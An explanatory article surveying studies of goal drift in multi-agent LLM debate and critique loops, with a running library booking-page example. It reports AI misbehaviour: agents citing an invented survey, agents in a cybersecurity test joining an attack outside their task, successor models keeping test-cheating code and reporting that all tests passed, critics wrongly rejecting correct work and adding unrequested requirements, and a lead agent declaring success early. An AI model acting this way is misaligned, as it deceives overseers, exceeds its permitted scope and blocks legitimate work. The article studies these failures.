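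The decline also appeared in the other setups. On the exam questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 60.3% after the first turn to 55.7% after the seventh with voting, and from 59.7% to 57.5% with consensus. The much smaller Qwen2 7B lost 3.7 points with voting and 2.4 with consensus.

### How one agent's mistake spreads

In one of the blank-filling questions, Jan dusted the dresser more often than the fan because the ___ was easier to reach. The answer is the dresser, and two of the three agents said so in the first turn. The third, a "practical household manager", objected that Jan might have dusted the fan less because it was harder to reach, so it proposed "fan" and changed "easier" to "harder" in the sentence.

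The vote still produced the right answer in that turn. In the next turn, the other two agents adopted the household manager's reasoning, and all three chose the fan. The argument persuaded them because the rewritten sentence is true, although that sentence no longer answers the question. Conformity is a poor explanation, because the majority moved to the minority's position.

In another debate, an agent supported a wrong figure for fights among Chinese schoolchildren by citing a 2015 health survey that doesn't exist. A second agent said it could confirm that the source was reliable. Its persona, a data analyst at the World Health Organization, gave it a reason to sound authoritative but no access to any data. By the next turn, all three agents had switched from the correct 19% to the invented 29%.

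Unsupported claims can spread in larger groups too. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) ran six agents for five rounds on 1,317 factual questions. Jamshidi measured the spread of unsupported claims with the reproduction number from epidemiology, where a value above 1 means an infection keeps spreading, and found a value of 1.08. When several agents repeat such a claim, they can appear to have confirmed it independently, though they may all have taken it from the same message.

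### What the experts saw in 170 debates

Becker and colleagues asked eight language technology researchers to label what went wrong in 170 debates that had drifted, with more than one label allowed per debate.

- Lack of progress, such as repetition or circular discussion: 35%.
- Poor feedback, including too much criticism and too much agreement: 26%.
- Lack of clarity, including overanalysis and insignificant changes: 25%.
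- Failure to comply with the task: 21%.
- Errors of logic and gaps in knowledge: 16% each.

Becker and colleagues suggest that once agents have agreed and have little left to discuss, they start proposing small changes, which can lower a score even though repetition alone can't. In one translation debate, the agents had settled on "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending". One agent called this a good translation but said it could be more formal, which nobody had asked for. A turn later, all three preferred "To make such an assertion would be presumptuous and condescending".

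These labels describe drifting debates but don't establish what caused the drift. The researchers looked only at debates that had drifted, and debates that stayed on course may have been just as repetitive. They saw only the turn where the score fell and the one before it. No two of them labelled the same debate, so how often they would have agreed is unknown. In 17% of the debates, they found none of the listed errors.

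### What the drift rates mean

The translation example also shows a problem with the highest drift rates. The two versions mean nearly the same thing, but the score fell from 56.59 to 0 on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. The new version happens to share no three-word sequence with the reference.

The main results for translations, paraphrases and summaries use BERTScore, which compares meaning more flexibly but still measures similarity to a reference text. Any fall in the score, however small, counts as drift. Suppose a group writes seven equally good summaries, one per turn, and their scores differ only by chance. The debate avoids drift only if the first summary scores lowest, which happens one time in seven, so chance alone would give a drift rate of 86%. If the group left the summary unchanged on some turns and wrote only four different ones, the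 rate would be 75%. The reported rates for these three tasks are between 75% and 89%, about what chance would produce.

The results after the seventh turn are more informative, since chance should improve about as many texts as it worsens. Among summaries, 38% got better and 54% got worse, which is a fairly close split. Among translations, 13% got better and 70% got worse, which is too lopsided to be noise. The translations moved away from the reference, though a reader might not find them worse.

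On the tasks with right and wrong answers, a lower score means the agents made real mistakes, but it doesn't show that they were pursuing a different objective. In most cases they were probably still trying to answer the question. The net losses were also small. On graduate-level science, 8.7% of debates got worse and 8.1% got better.

The instruction-following task is closest to a design brief, and its net loss was larger, at almost six points. In one debate, the agents had to repeat a question word for word and then name the actor who played Gandalf. They did this correctly in the first turn. In the second, a "pop culture enthusiast" agent called the answer accurate but added a note about Gandalf's two versions. Another agent approved, and the result no longer followed the instruction. The added note is much more like an unrequested feature on the library's page than a reworded translation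 is.

Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 date from 2024, so the rates may be outdated. Becker and colleagues also ran the exam questions with the newer GPT-5 mini and reported that 59% of debates got worse. But the same results imply that GPT-5 mini didn't keep a correct answer through all seven turns in any of 355 debates. This is hard to believe, and an error in extracting or scoring the answers seems at least as likely as such severe drift.

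Becker and colleagues also built an automatic drift detector, DRIFTJudge, and a feedback agent, DRIFTPolicy.

### When agents give in to one another

Language models tend to agree with what a user seems to believe, a tendency called sycophancy, and researchers have asked whether models treat other agents the same way. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) defines disagreement collapse as a failure in which at least one agent has the correct answer but the group doesn't unanimously agree on it. The group may agree on a wrong answer or remain divided. The study also measures how often an agent gives up a correct answer during a disagreement.

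*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tried to prevent agents from abandoning correct answers by telling them that they would be rewarded for being correct, but the number of switches from correct to incorrect answers did not appear to fall. This makes sense if the agents sincerely accept bad arguments, as they seemed to in the debate about the fan, because an agent that thinks it is correcting itself has no reason to keep its original answer.

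*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that agents correcting their own answers in isolation did better than copies of the same model debating without guidance. Copies of one model often share the same blind spots, so a second copy may make an agent more confident without giving it new information.

### Debate or a simple vote

Debate usually ends in a vote, so an experiment has to separate the effect of talking from the effect of having several answers to choose from. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) did this on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medical questions and common sense. Five agents answered each question independently. The researchers took a vote either immediately or after the agents had read one another's answers and revised their own. The table shows average accuracy when every agent could see all the others' answers.

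| Model | One agent | Vote without discussion | Vote after two rounds of debate | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

For both models, voting immediately was more accurate than debating, and long debates did worse than short ones. Debate hurt accuracy most on arithmetic, where Qwen2.5 7B agents were right 99% of the time when they voted without discussion but only 67% after five rounds of debate. A single agent was right 81% of the time. In two further tests, a larger model with 32 billion parameters did about equally well with voting and with the better forms of debate.

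Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which agents treat each answer they read as evidence. Suppose an agent has seen three pieces of evidence for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It then reads five more answers from similar agents. On average, three of those are also right, which makes six out of ten and leaves its belief at 60%. Chance can lead a group to settle on either answer, but the average belief in the right answer doesn't improve with discussion. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

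A majority vote is more accurate than the average agent. If five agents each have an independent 60% chance of choosing the right one of two answers, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. Discussion can reduce this advantage, because the agents' errors are no longer independent once they have read one another's mistakes.

The martingale model is based on counts of answers, not on the quality of the arguments, so it excludes by assumption the main reason for holding a debate. But the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. In a further test on news summaries, similarity to the reference also barely changed over three rounds, which is another reason to doubt that the high drift rate for summaries reflects a real loss of quality.

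Debate did better than voting in some cases. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on professional medicine and voting scored 82.4%. The gap is about five questions in a test of 272, so it could easily be luck. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) compared the methods at equal computing budgets and found debate slightly ahead on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out. It also cites earlier work in which debate helped most when the agents' first answers were wrong in different ways. Critics with different information about the library's page, such as a screenshot for one and a speed test for another, might therefore benefit more from discussion than three copies reading the same code.

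A little more conformity can also help. Choi and colleagues tried a rule that required any agent whose answer matched the majority to keep that answer. Average accuracy with Qwen2.5 7B rose by about three points after two rounds of debate, almost to the level of the simple vote. The rule would have protected the correct majority in the debate about the fan, but it also protects a majority that is wrong.

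The same trade-off appears in the type-size example. If the three critics vote before any discussion, position 0 wins by two to one and the type stays as the librarian asked. If they average their positions first, they vote unanimously for 0.2. But if two of the three had started at 0.6, an early vote would have chosen 0.6, which is further from the brief than the 0.4 they would have reached by averaging.

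## How agents adopt another agent's goal or put their own role first

An agent's goal can change even when its instructions stay the same. This differs from a critic giving way over type size, which changes only its opinion of the page. The agent may continue a pattern in its context, such as a predecessor's habit of adding features. Or it may treat its own part of the job as the whole job, as when a security critic keeps demanding protections until the library's page is too slow to use.

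### A trading fund with two goals

Much of the evidence on copied patterns comes from simulated stock trading, where a program can be used to check which goal an agent's purchases serve. Arike and colleagues had a language model manage an invented fund. In each simulated quarter, the agent received money, read the news, and bought or sold shares. The fast-growing companies were also heavy polluters, so the agent could not maximise profit and minimise emissions at the same time.

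In some runs, the agent had one of two goals and received e-mails and news stories that favoured the other. A pension fund might complain that low returns were hurting retirees, but no message told the agent to change its goal. In other runs, which used goal switching, the agent's real goal was to cut emissions, but its instructions told it to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion. The agent then had to notice for itself that the fund had reached that amount, sell the polluting shares and buy clean ones.

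The main drift score was

$$D = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_e$ is the share of available money the agent put into companies that suited its assigned goal, and $\phi_b$ is the same share in a run without pressure or switching. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, drift was 0.2. A second score measured inaction, meaning the extra share of the portfolio still in the wrong companies at the end.

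The four models date from 2024, so the results describe older models. All of them drifted to some extent. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 goal-switching runs, even after 64 quarters, though in the hardest runs it failed to sell a few polluting shares. Drift scores were generally higher for inaction than for purchases. A design agent would show the same drift through inaction if it stopped adding account features but left the login screen in place.

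### Copying the record

A long first phase puts more text between the instructions and the agent's next decision, and it fills the context with examples of the agent chasing profit. Arike and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations for drift.

They first replaced the whole profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. The instructions were just as far back in the context, but there was no profit-seeking to copy. Almost all the drift scores were much lower, so distance alone explains little of the drift.

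Arike and colleagues then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. An agent that copied this pattern would write nonsense, fail to trade and receive the maximum drift score. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, and it tended to be highest in the models that had drifted most in the original test. But most of those correlations were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive. The test also shows that models repeat what is in their context, which is not quite the same as adopting a goal.

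In a third test, two models each continued the other's record. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record than when it continued its own. Sonnet began to buy the wrong shares when it continued GPT-4o mini's record. Most of these differences were not statistically significant either, but they were a reason to study what happens when an agent takes over from one that has already drifted.

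### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven newer model variants in the same trading simulation. When these models ran the fund from the start, with profit as their goal and messages pressing them to lower emissions, they showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then gave them the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten more quarters.

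They repeated the handover with goal switching. GPT-4o mini ran the first phase of 16 or 32 quarters and the next ten quarters, and then the newer model took over.

| Model | After taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure | Consistently reached zero drift after a 16-quarter first phase | After a 32-quarter first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the goal | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 mini | Returned to the goal | No | No |
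| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually identified the goal but fell short | Yes | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually identified the goal but fell short | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Typically adopted some drift | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | No | No |

"Adopted the drift" covers both making the drift worse and being slow to correct it. Menon and colleagues scored the whole portfolio, so a successor started with a bad score and kept it until it sold the unsuitable shares it had inherited. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the score worse after the pressure handover. In the longer goal-switching runs, by contrast, most models put new money into the right companies but kept the old holdings. Qwen3-235B also kept old holdings in a goal-switching run that it had managed from the start. It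 described two shares as "prime candidates for sale", then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell.

All the pressure handovers used the same GPT-4o mini run, so an unusually persuasive record could have affected every model. The effect was also much weaker in a second simulation, where agents ordered a queue of emergency patients and only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after the pressure handover. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for ambiguity than managing a fund.

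An agent can also adopt the goal of another agent that is still running. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had recognised that the attack was outside their task. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) cites the evaluator METR's finding that the agents joined partly from "a general inclination to help their 'peers'".

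### Inheriting a half-finished design

Suppose a new generator takes over the library's page after six rounds and reads the whole discussion, in which the previous generator and critic praised each new feature. The trading results suggest it may keep adding features even with the librarian's brief at the top of its context. An obvious precaution is to give it the brief and the current files but not the discussion.

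Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, tested this precaution on real software bugs and used automatic tests to check the repairs. One model started each repair and another from the same company finished it. The second model always received the edited files, but only sometimes received the record of how the first had worked.

| Handover | Repairs that passed, with the full record | With the files only |
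|---|---|---|
| Claude, weaker to stronger model | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT, weaker to stronger model | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Claude, stronger to weaker model | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT, stronger to weaker model | 81.0% | 75.4% |

A weaker model's record hindered the stronger model, while a stronger model's record helped the weaker one. Discarding the history therefore helps only when the history is poor, and an agent in a drifting loop may not know that it is. Discarding it can also lose hard-won knowledge. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), each agent in a chain of eight inherited only a 300-character note from the one before. Between 19% and 48% of what a single agent gained from its history was lost this way. Agents that received the complete record lost nothing.

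Clearing an agent's context doesn't remove earlier cheating from the files it works on. Wu and colleagues had models take over sessions in which a weaker model had already misbehaved, for instance by cheating on a coding test. Five leading models from autumn 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, handled 81% of these takeovers properly, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code.

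In one case, the earlier model had added a line that returned a wrong answer for a single input so that the code would pass a faulty test. Opus 5.5 called the test a typo but kept the line and reported that all tests passed. Astra deleted the line. When the new model was shown exactly what its predecessor had changed, it almost always restored an edited test file, but it still kept special-case code in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22.

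None of these experiments measured whether a design still suited its designer. The trading agents chose between two opposed goals, and the right choice was always fairly clear. The software repairs had to pass tests. A booking page, however, can take many acceptable forms, and it may drift because plausible additions accumulate, without any rival goal. This could make inherited drift harder for a successor to notice, because a login screen in the files looks like any other finished feature. The successor would have to compare the page with the original brief to find that nobody asked for a login screen.

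### When a subtask becomes the whole task

An agent can drift from the objective without copying another agent. In a search example from Shen and colleagues, an agent had to identify an actress before it could answer a question. Its first search found her, but it ran three more searches on the same film, continuing the subtask instead of moving on to the question.

Dividing the work among agents makes this easier, because each agent can finish its own subtask perfectly while the whole project fails. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine. Both had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The team's project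 manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each coder.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points with two less capable models. Agents in teams were less likely to check the finished system for dangerous errors. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as somebody else's responsibility.

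The brief didn't rank its two goals, so the gap measures how far the team departed from the single agent's choice, not from a ranking the designer gave. But the brief described a missed case as fatal, which makes it hard to believe that a hospital would have preferred the team's version. Having agents review one another's modules did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy gave one coder authority over the safety of the whole system and gave everyone a written safety specification. For the library's page, the equivalent would be an agent assigned to open the complete page on an old phone and allowed to change any part of it.

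### Checkers that refuse good work

A critic's subtask is to find faults. If it puts that subtask first, it will keep finding them after the work is good enough, as the verifier does in Shen and colleagues' example of goal drift. They call this over-rejection and warn that the repeated revisions can turn a success into a failure.

They did not measure how often this happens, but they tested a verifier that could reject a search agent's answer up to three times. Without special training, the verifier lowered the average score from 42.7 to about 41.6 out of 100 and lengthened the runs from 6.4 turns to 7.8. When the verifier was trained with a reward for the final result, the score rose to about 44.9. Both models were small, and other verifier errors could explain the initial fall, but the improvement suggests that a verifier does better when its reward depends on the shared task. Shen and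 colleagues' own remedy is a separate steering agent that intervenes while the others work.

Measured rates of wrongful rejection vary widely. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones, while a reviewer from another model family rejected 2%. The answering model ignored 15 of the self-reviewer's 18 wrongful rejections, and those answers stayed correct. It complied with the other three, and those answers became wrong. A model instructed to address every comment would not be able to ignore wrongful rejections.

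The critic's reasons can sound convincing even when they are wrong. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models reviewing correct code justified many of their wrongful rejections with confident explanations that introduced unstated requirements or speculative failures. A critic might similarly reject the booking page because it keeps no log of cancellations. If the generator then adds a log, the critic has in effect added a requirement to the brief.

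Trying again after a wrongful rejection may not help. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs written by models and found that 88% to 96% of wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every attempt at a task, good or bad. A loop with such a checker will run until it reaches its round limit. Repeated review can also produce more false alarms. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) planted errors in documents and scored reviewers on both finding the errors and avoiding false alarms. A single review scored 0.376, while reviews over several rounds scored 0.263 to 0.303.

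Anthropic's engineer had a critic whose reasoning led it to approve faulty work. Making such a critic stricter risks the opposite error, rejecting correct work. A simple precaution is to ask for the critic's reasoning before its verdict. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested model reviewers on hardware designs, the reviewers rarely missed faults but routinely rejected correct designs, and this change produced the largest improvement.

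### Two reasonable critics and a slow page

Role goals can cause drift even when no critic makes a mistake. Suppose the library's loop has a security critic and an accessibility critic, and the librarian would call the page quick if it loads on an old phone within three seconds (an invented figure).

| Round | Critic | Request | Loading time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | | | 1.6 seconds |
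| 1 | Security | A script that blocks automated bookings | 2.1 seconds |
| 2 | Accessibility | A player that reads the page aloud | 2.6 seconds |
| 3 | Security | A check of each visitor's phone number | 3.0 seconds |
| 4 | Accessibility | A downloadable typeface that is easier to read | 3.5 seconds |

Each request is defensible, and none adds more than half a second. With only the security critic, the page would have loaded in 2.5 seconds, and with only the accessibility critic, in 2.6. Together, the two critics' requests break the librarian's requirement, although neither critic has persuaded the other of anything. Both can truthfully report that the page has improved. Loading time gets worse because nobody is responsible for it, much as nobody in the sepsis team was responsible for the safety of the whole system.

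The generator could resist by pointing to the brief, but repeated appeals to security can make it give in. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 requests in a row on software for a payment service. Their instructions were to put speed first and rely on a stored login check instead of repeating the check before sensitive operations. The code contained comments with reasons to repeat the check. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking them in all ten runs. It barely drifted when the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

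Two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, showed little drift in that test, so the effect depends on the model. Saebo and colleagues wrote the comments to be persuasive, and the strongest ones imitated official notices. A security critic's remarks would usually be milder, but they would arrive every round and appeal to the same value. The experiments didn't test accessibility or other values unrelated to safety, so it is unclear whether the accessibility critic would have a similar effect.

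### When an agent should change course

Agents sometimes need to depart from their original instructions. If the librarian sees a draft and decides that a read-aloud player matters more than speed, an agent that keeps defending the old brief is drifting from the objective. Menon and colleagues warn that drift-resistant agents may also lack corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction. Nor does a good drift score guarantee good behavior. In their hospital simulation, agents scored perfectly by putting insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill the uninsured patients were.

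An agent can resist inherited drift and still adapt when the designer changes its goal. In another trading test, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and the researchers then rewrote its standing instructions to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet with reasoning usually switched, saying in one run that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate". The GPT models switched reliably, including GPT-5.1, which had also been the best at resisting inherited drift. The habit of continuing a pattern can therefore make an agent copy a predecessor's drift and also ignore the designer's new instructions.

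Whether agents follow a changed goal also depends on where the designer states it. When the standing instructions called for profit and a later user message called for low emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the standing instructions in every run, while the Gemini models and Sonnet without reasoning mostly followed the message. If the librarian mentions a change only in the conversation, some agents may keep following the old brief, and if somebody edits the brief without announcing it, others may not notice. Updating the brief and announcing the change should prevent both problems, although Menon and colleagues did not test the combination.

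## How the arrangement of generators and critics changes the result

The builder of a critique loop has to decide which agents can rewrite the design, which can reject it, what each agent sees, and whether they all run on the same model. These decisions are easy to change, and several experiments have compared the alternatives.

### Twelve arrangements on the same design tasks

*LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (Kanamarlapudi and K, 2026) compared 12 arrangements of generators and critics on eight software design tasks, ranging from a URL shortener to a billing system. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the designs, which were documents, not working programs. Two Claude models and GPT-OSS then graded every final design from 1 to 5 on a 12-part rubric. The combined score counts each Claude model's grade twice and GPT-OSS's once.

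| Arrangement | Combined | GPT-OSS 120B | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic demands that whole sections be rewritten | 4.637 | 4.415 | 4.553 | 4.834 | $0.43 |
| Critic runs on a different model | 4.606 | 4.473 | 4.406 | 4.872 | $0.27 |
| Three agents take turns leading | 4.596 | 4.466 | 4.459 | 4.799 | $0.54 |
| Three specialist critics | 4.552 | 4.441 | 4.408 | 4.753 | $0.18 |
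| One draft, no review | 4.514 | 4.342 | 4.361 | 4.754 | $0.08 |
| One agent revises its own draft | 4.503 | 4.353 | 4.339 | 4.742 | $0.33 |
| Critic runs on the same model | 4.493 | 4.370 | 4.286 | 4.763 | $0.42 |
| Critic accepts or rejects the whole design | 4.431 | 4.345 | 4.263 | 4.642 | $0.20 |
| Debate with a judge | 4.353 | 4.391 | 4.195 | 4.493 | $0.15 |
| Three designs merged with the rubric as a guide | 4.326 | 4.299 | 4.160 | 4.507 | $0.34 |
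| Three designs merged naively | 3.752 | 3.944 | 3.443 | 3.965 | $0.34 |
| Three designs merged "dialectically" | 3.655 | 3.734 | 3.595 | 3.675 | $0.33 |

Kanamarlapudi and K write that all three graders rank demanded rewrites first and review by a different model second, but in their table only Opus ranks demanded rewrites first. GPT-OSS and Sonnet both rank review by a different model higher, while Opus ranks it fourth. The paper also reports 520 runs, although 12 arrangements, eight tasks and five repetitions make 480.

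GPT-OSS also had a conflict of interest, because it graded designs it had helped produce. It was the critic in the different-model arrangement and one of the three agents that took turns leading, and it ranked those two arrangements first and second. But this doesn't explain why a different model made a better critic than the same model. GPT-OSS put the gain at 0.103 points, while the two graders with no part in the designs put it slightly higher, Sonnet at 0.109 and Opus at 0.120. The advantage of a different-model critic is probably the study's most solid result, although it comes from a single pair of models.

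Same-model review, by contrast, did no better than no review and cost about five times as much. Excluding the three merging methods, the arrangement explained only 14.5% of the variation in scores. The rest came from the task, chance and other factors.

Merging did badly because the merging agent read about 25,000 tokens but wrote only 4,200 to 5,200. One naive merge dropped the entire error-handling section, and one "dialectical" merge reduced three designs of 33,000 characters each to one of 20,420. A brief loses detail in much the same way when it is summarized. A merging agent with more room to write might do better, so the low scores are weak evidence against merging in general.

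### Rewrites that a simple brief may not need

In the top-scoring arrangement, the critic played a senior architect with no patience for textbook answers. When it rejected a section, the generator had to redo that section with a new approach instead of patching it. Kanamarlapudi and K credit the critic's prompt alone for the improvement over a critic that only accepted or rejected designs, but the generator's instructions also differed. In three quarters of the runs, the critic still had not accepted the design after five rounds.

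The largest gains were in scalability (0.69 points) and security (0.66), which matter a great deal for a service with millions of users. But the advantage over the simpler critic was greatest on the simple tasks, which Kanamarlapudi and K take as evidence that even straightforward designs benefit from more rigour. Another explanation is that the graders reward elaboration whether or not the task needs it. The generator's instructions required sections on capacity, scalability and reliability in every design, even the one for the address shortener. In one run, the architect demanded timeout strategies and fallback plans for the five most likely failures, which would be drift if the design were for a page that books one meeting room in a village library.

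Scores for the rubric's "right-sizing/simplicity" part might settle the question, but Kanamarlapudi and K don't report them. Scalability and security aren't among the rubric's 12 listed parts, so it isn't clear how the graders measured those gains. No person judged the designs. The scores therefore show which arrangement produced the documents that three models rated most thorough. A designer who wanted something small might well have ranked them differently.

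### When the reviewer may rewrite the work

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used hidden tests instead of model graders. One model wrote a program to solve a competition problem. A reviewer then read the problem and the program, without running anything, and submitted either the original or its own corrected version. The table gives the share of 116 problems for which the final program passed.

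| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by Codex GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed Codex's programs, it repaired 26 that had failed and broke five that had worked. When Codex reviewed Claude's, it repaired three and broke 13. Using a different model as the reviewer therefore helped a great deal in one order and hurt in the other, apparently mainly because Claude was better at these problems. The difference between the two mixed orders (89.7% against 82.8%) was not statistically significant, so it is less certain than the effect of each reviewer on each writer.

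The cheapest good option was to have Claude write the program with no reviewer. This cost $0.23 per problem, while having Codex write it and Claude review it cost $0.44 and did no better.

The 13 broken programs show the risk of letting a reviewer decide the final version. When a critic can only comment, the generator may ignore bad advice, as the self-reviewing model described earlier mostly did. The reviewers in this experiment could overwrite a correct program directly, and nobody ran both versions to see which one worked.

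### Different models find different faults

Suppose that two critics each find 40% of the faults in a page. If they find the same ones, the second critic adds nothing. If their findings are independent, together they find

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^2 = 0.64$$

or 64%. A second model is useful to the extent that its blind spots differ from those of the first.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on 150 errors planted in 30 program modules, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written all 30. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, each in a new session, together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Of the errors that at least one review in a pair found, 41.2% were found by both when the models differed, compared with 52.2% when both reviews were by Opus.

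This result may be due to GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than to variety. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better a reviewer than the model that had written the work. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a stronger one.

Song discarded one run of same-model reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. The comparison depends on the remaining same-model records, which have no raw model output to check them against.

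Both experiments suggest choosing a critic that is at least as capable as the generator and, if two candidates are about equally good, preferring one that is a different model from the generator. The mixed pair still missed more than 40% of the planted errors.

### An opinion and a measurement

A second model's critique is still only an opinion. In some kinds of design, a program can check the same point by calculation, and comparing the two shows how good the opinion was.

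In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) had agents design material models, which predict how a material such as rubber or skin resists being stretched. A generator called the Creator wrote each model as a small neural network. A critic called the Inspector read the code and judged whether the model obeyed nine physical rules. If it found a violation, the Creator had to revise the model.

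One rule says that turning an object round must not change the energy stored in it. If $F$ describes how the material has deformed, $Q$ is a rotation and $\Psi$ is the stored energy, then

$$\Psi(QF) = \Psi(F)$$

The Inspector judged this by reading the program. Separately, a test program calculated both sides of the equation for many deformations and rotations. A single mismatch proves that the model breaks the rule, but a model that passes every test could still fail on an untested case.

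Tacke and colleagues used such tests to count how many of the approved models were physically valid. In a third arrangement, the Inspector could run the tests itself but was told to do so only when it was unsure.

| Model behind both agents | Creator alone | With the Inspector | With an Inspector that could run the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47% | 60% | 83% |

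With Opus, about one in ten unchecked models was invalid. The Inspector appeared to halve that rate, but each rate is based on 120 models, so the difference is about six models and could be due to chance. For Kimi, access to the tests helped more than the Inspector's assessment did.

The Opus Inspector's objections were much less reliable than its approvals. Of the models it rejected without running tests, 97% were valid. Tacke and colleagues consider this caution desirable, but in a long critique loop it would cause needless revisions. The tests removed most of these false alarms, and extra revisions that needed a new round of training fell from about one per run to 0.08.

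Tacke and colleagues also report that, with Opus, the Creator fixed 90% of newly raised violations in its next attempt. But they counted a violation as fixed when the Inspector stopped objecting. Most objections from the Inspector without tests were false, so the 90% mainly measures how quickly the Creator could satisfy the Inspector.

Opus approved no fewer invalid models when it had the tests, apparently because it was sometimes confident in a wrong answer and didn't run them. Tacke and colleagues let the Inspector decide whether to run the tests because they wanted to measure the agents' own judgement. A system built for use could run every test on every model and reject any that failed one. The library could test loading time the same way, but not whether the page suits a village library.

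### Planners, workers and fresh starts

Larger projects need many generators, which can interfere with one another. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin's January 2026 account from the coding company Cursor, describes hundreds of agents working on one program for weeks. At first, all the agents had equal status. Each looked at a shared file, claimed a task and locked the file while updating it. Agents failed to release their locks, and 20 of them did about as much work as two or three. Even after Lin replaced the locks, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and no agent took charge of the whole project.

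Dividing the roles worked better. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and each worker completed one task without thinking about the rest. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. This solved most of the coordination problems, but Lin still needed periodic fresh starts "to combat drift and tunnel vision".

As in the handovers described earlier, a fresh start clears the context but not the files, so an unwanted login screen would survive it.

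Cursor later removed the judge to keep the system simple, Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases*, a follow-up from February. The lead agent then had to plan, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the job was done, and it sometimes declared success too early. Lin attributes this to the number of roles it had. In the final design, planners write no code, and workers have no information about the larger system. Each worker sends its planner a report that includes concerns and any departures from the task.

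Cursor also removed an agent that checked all the work before it entered the shared program, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. Requiring every change to be free of errors also slowed the work, because many agents abandoned their own tasks to fix the same small mistake. Lin instead accepted a low, steady rate of errors and recommends a final repair pass before release. That may work for small errors that a compiler can find, but an unwanted feature produces no error message, so it could easily survive the repair pass.

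### The browser they built

The agents' main project was a web browser. After about a week, Cursor's chief executive wrote that it "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, notes that the published code at first had no build instructions and was failing its automatic checks. Willison got the browser running after Cursor added instructions. Pages were legible and looked mostly correct, though the Google search button had a huge plus sign floating near it.

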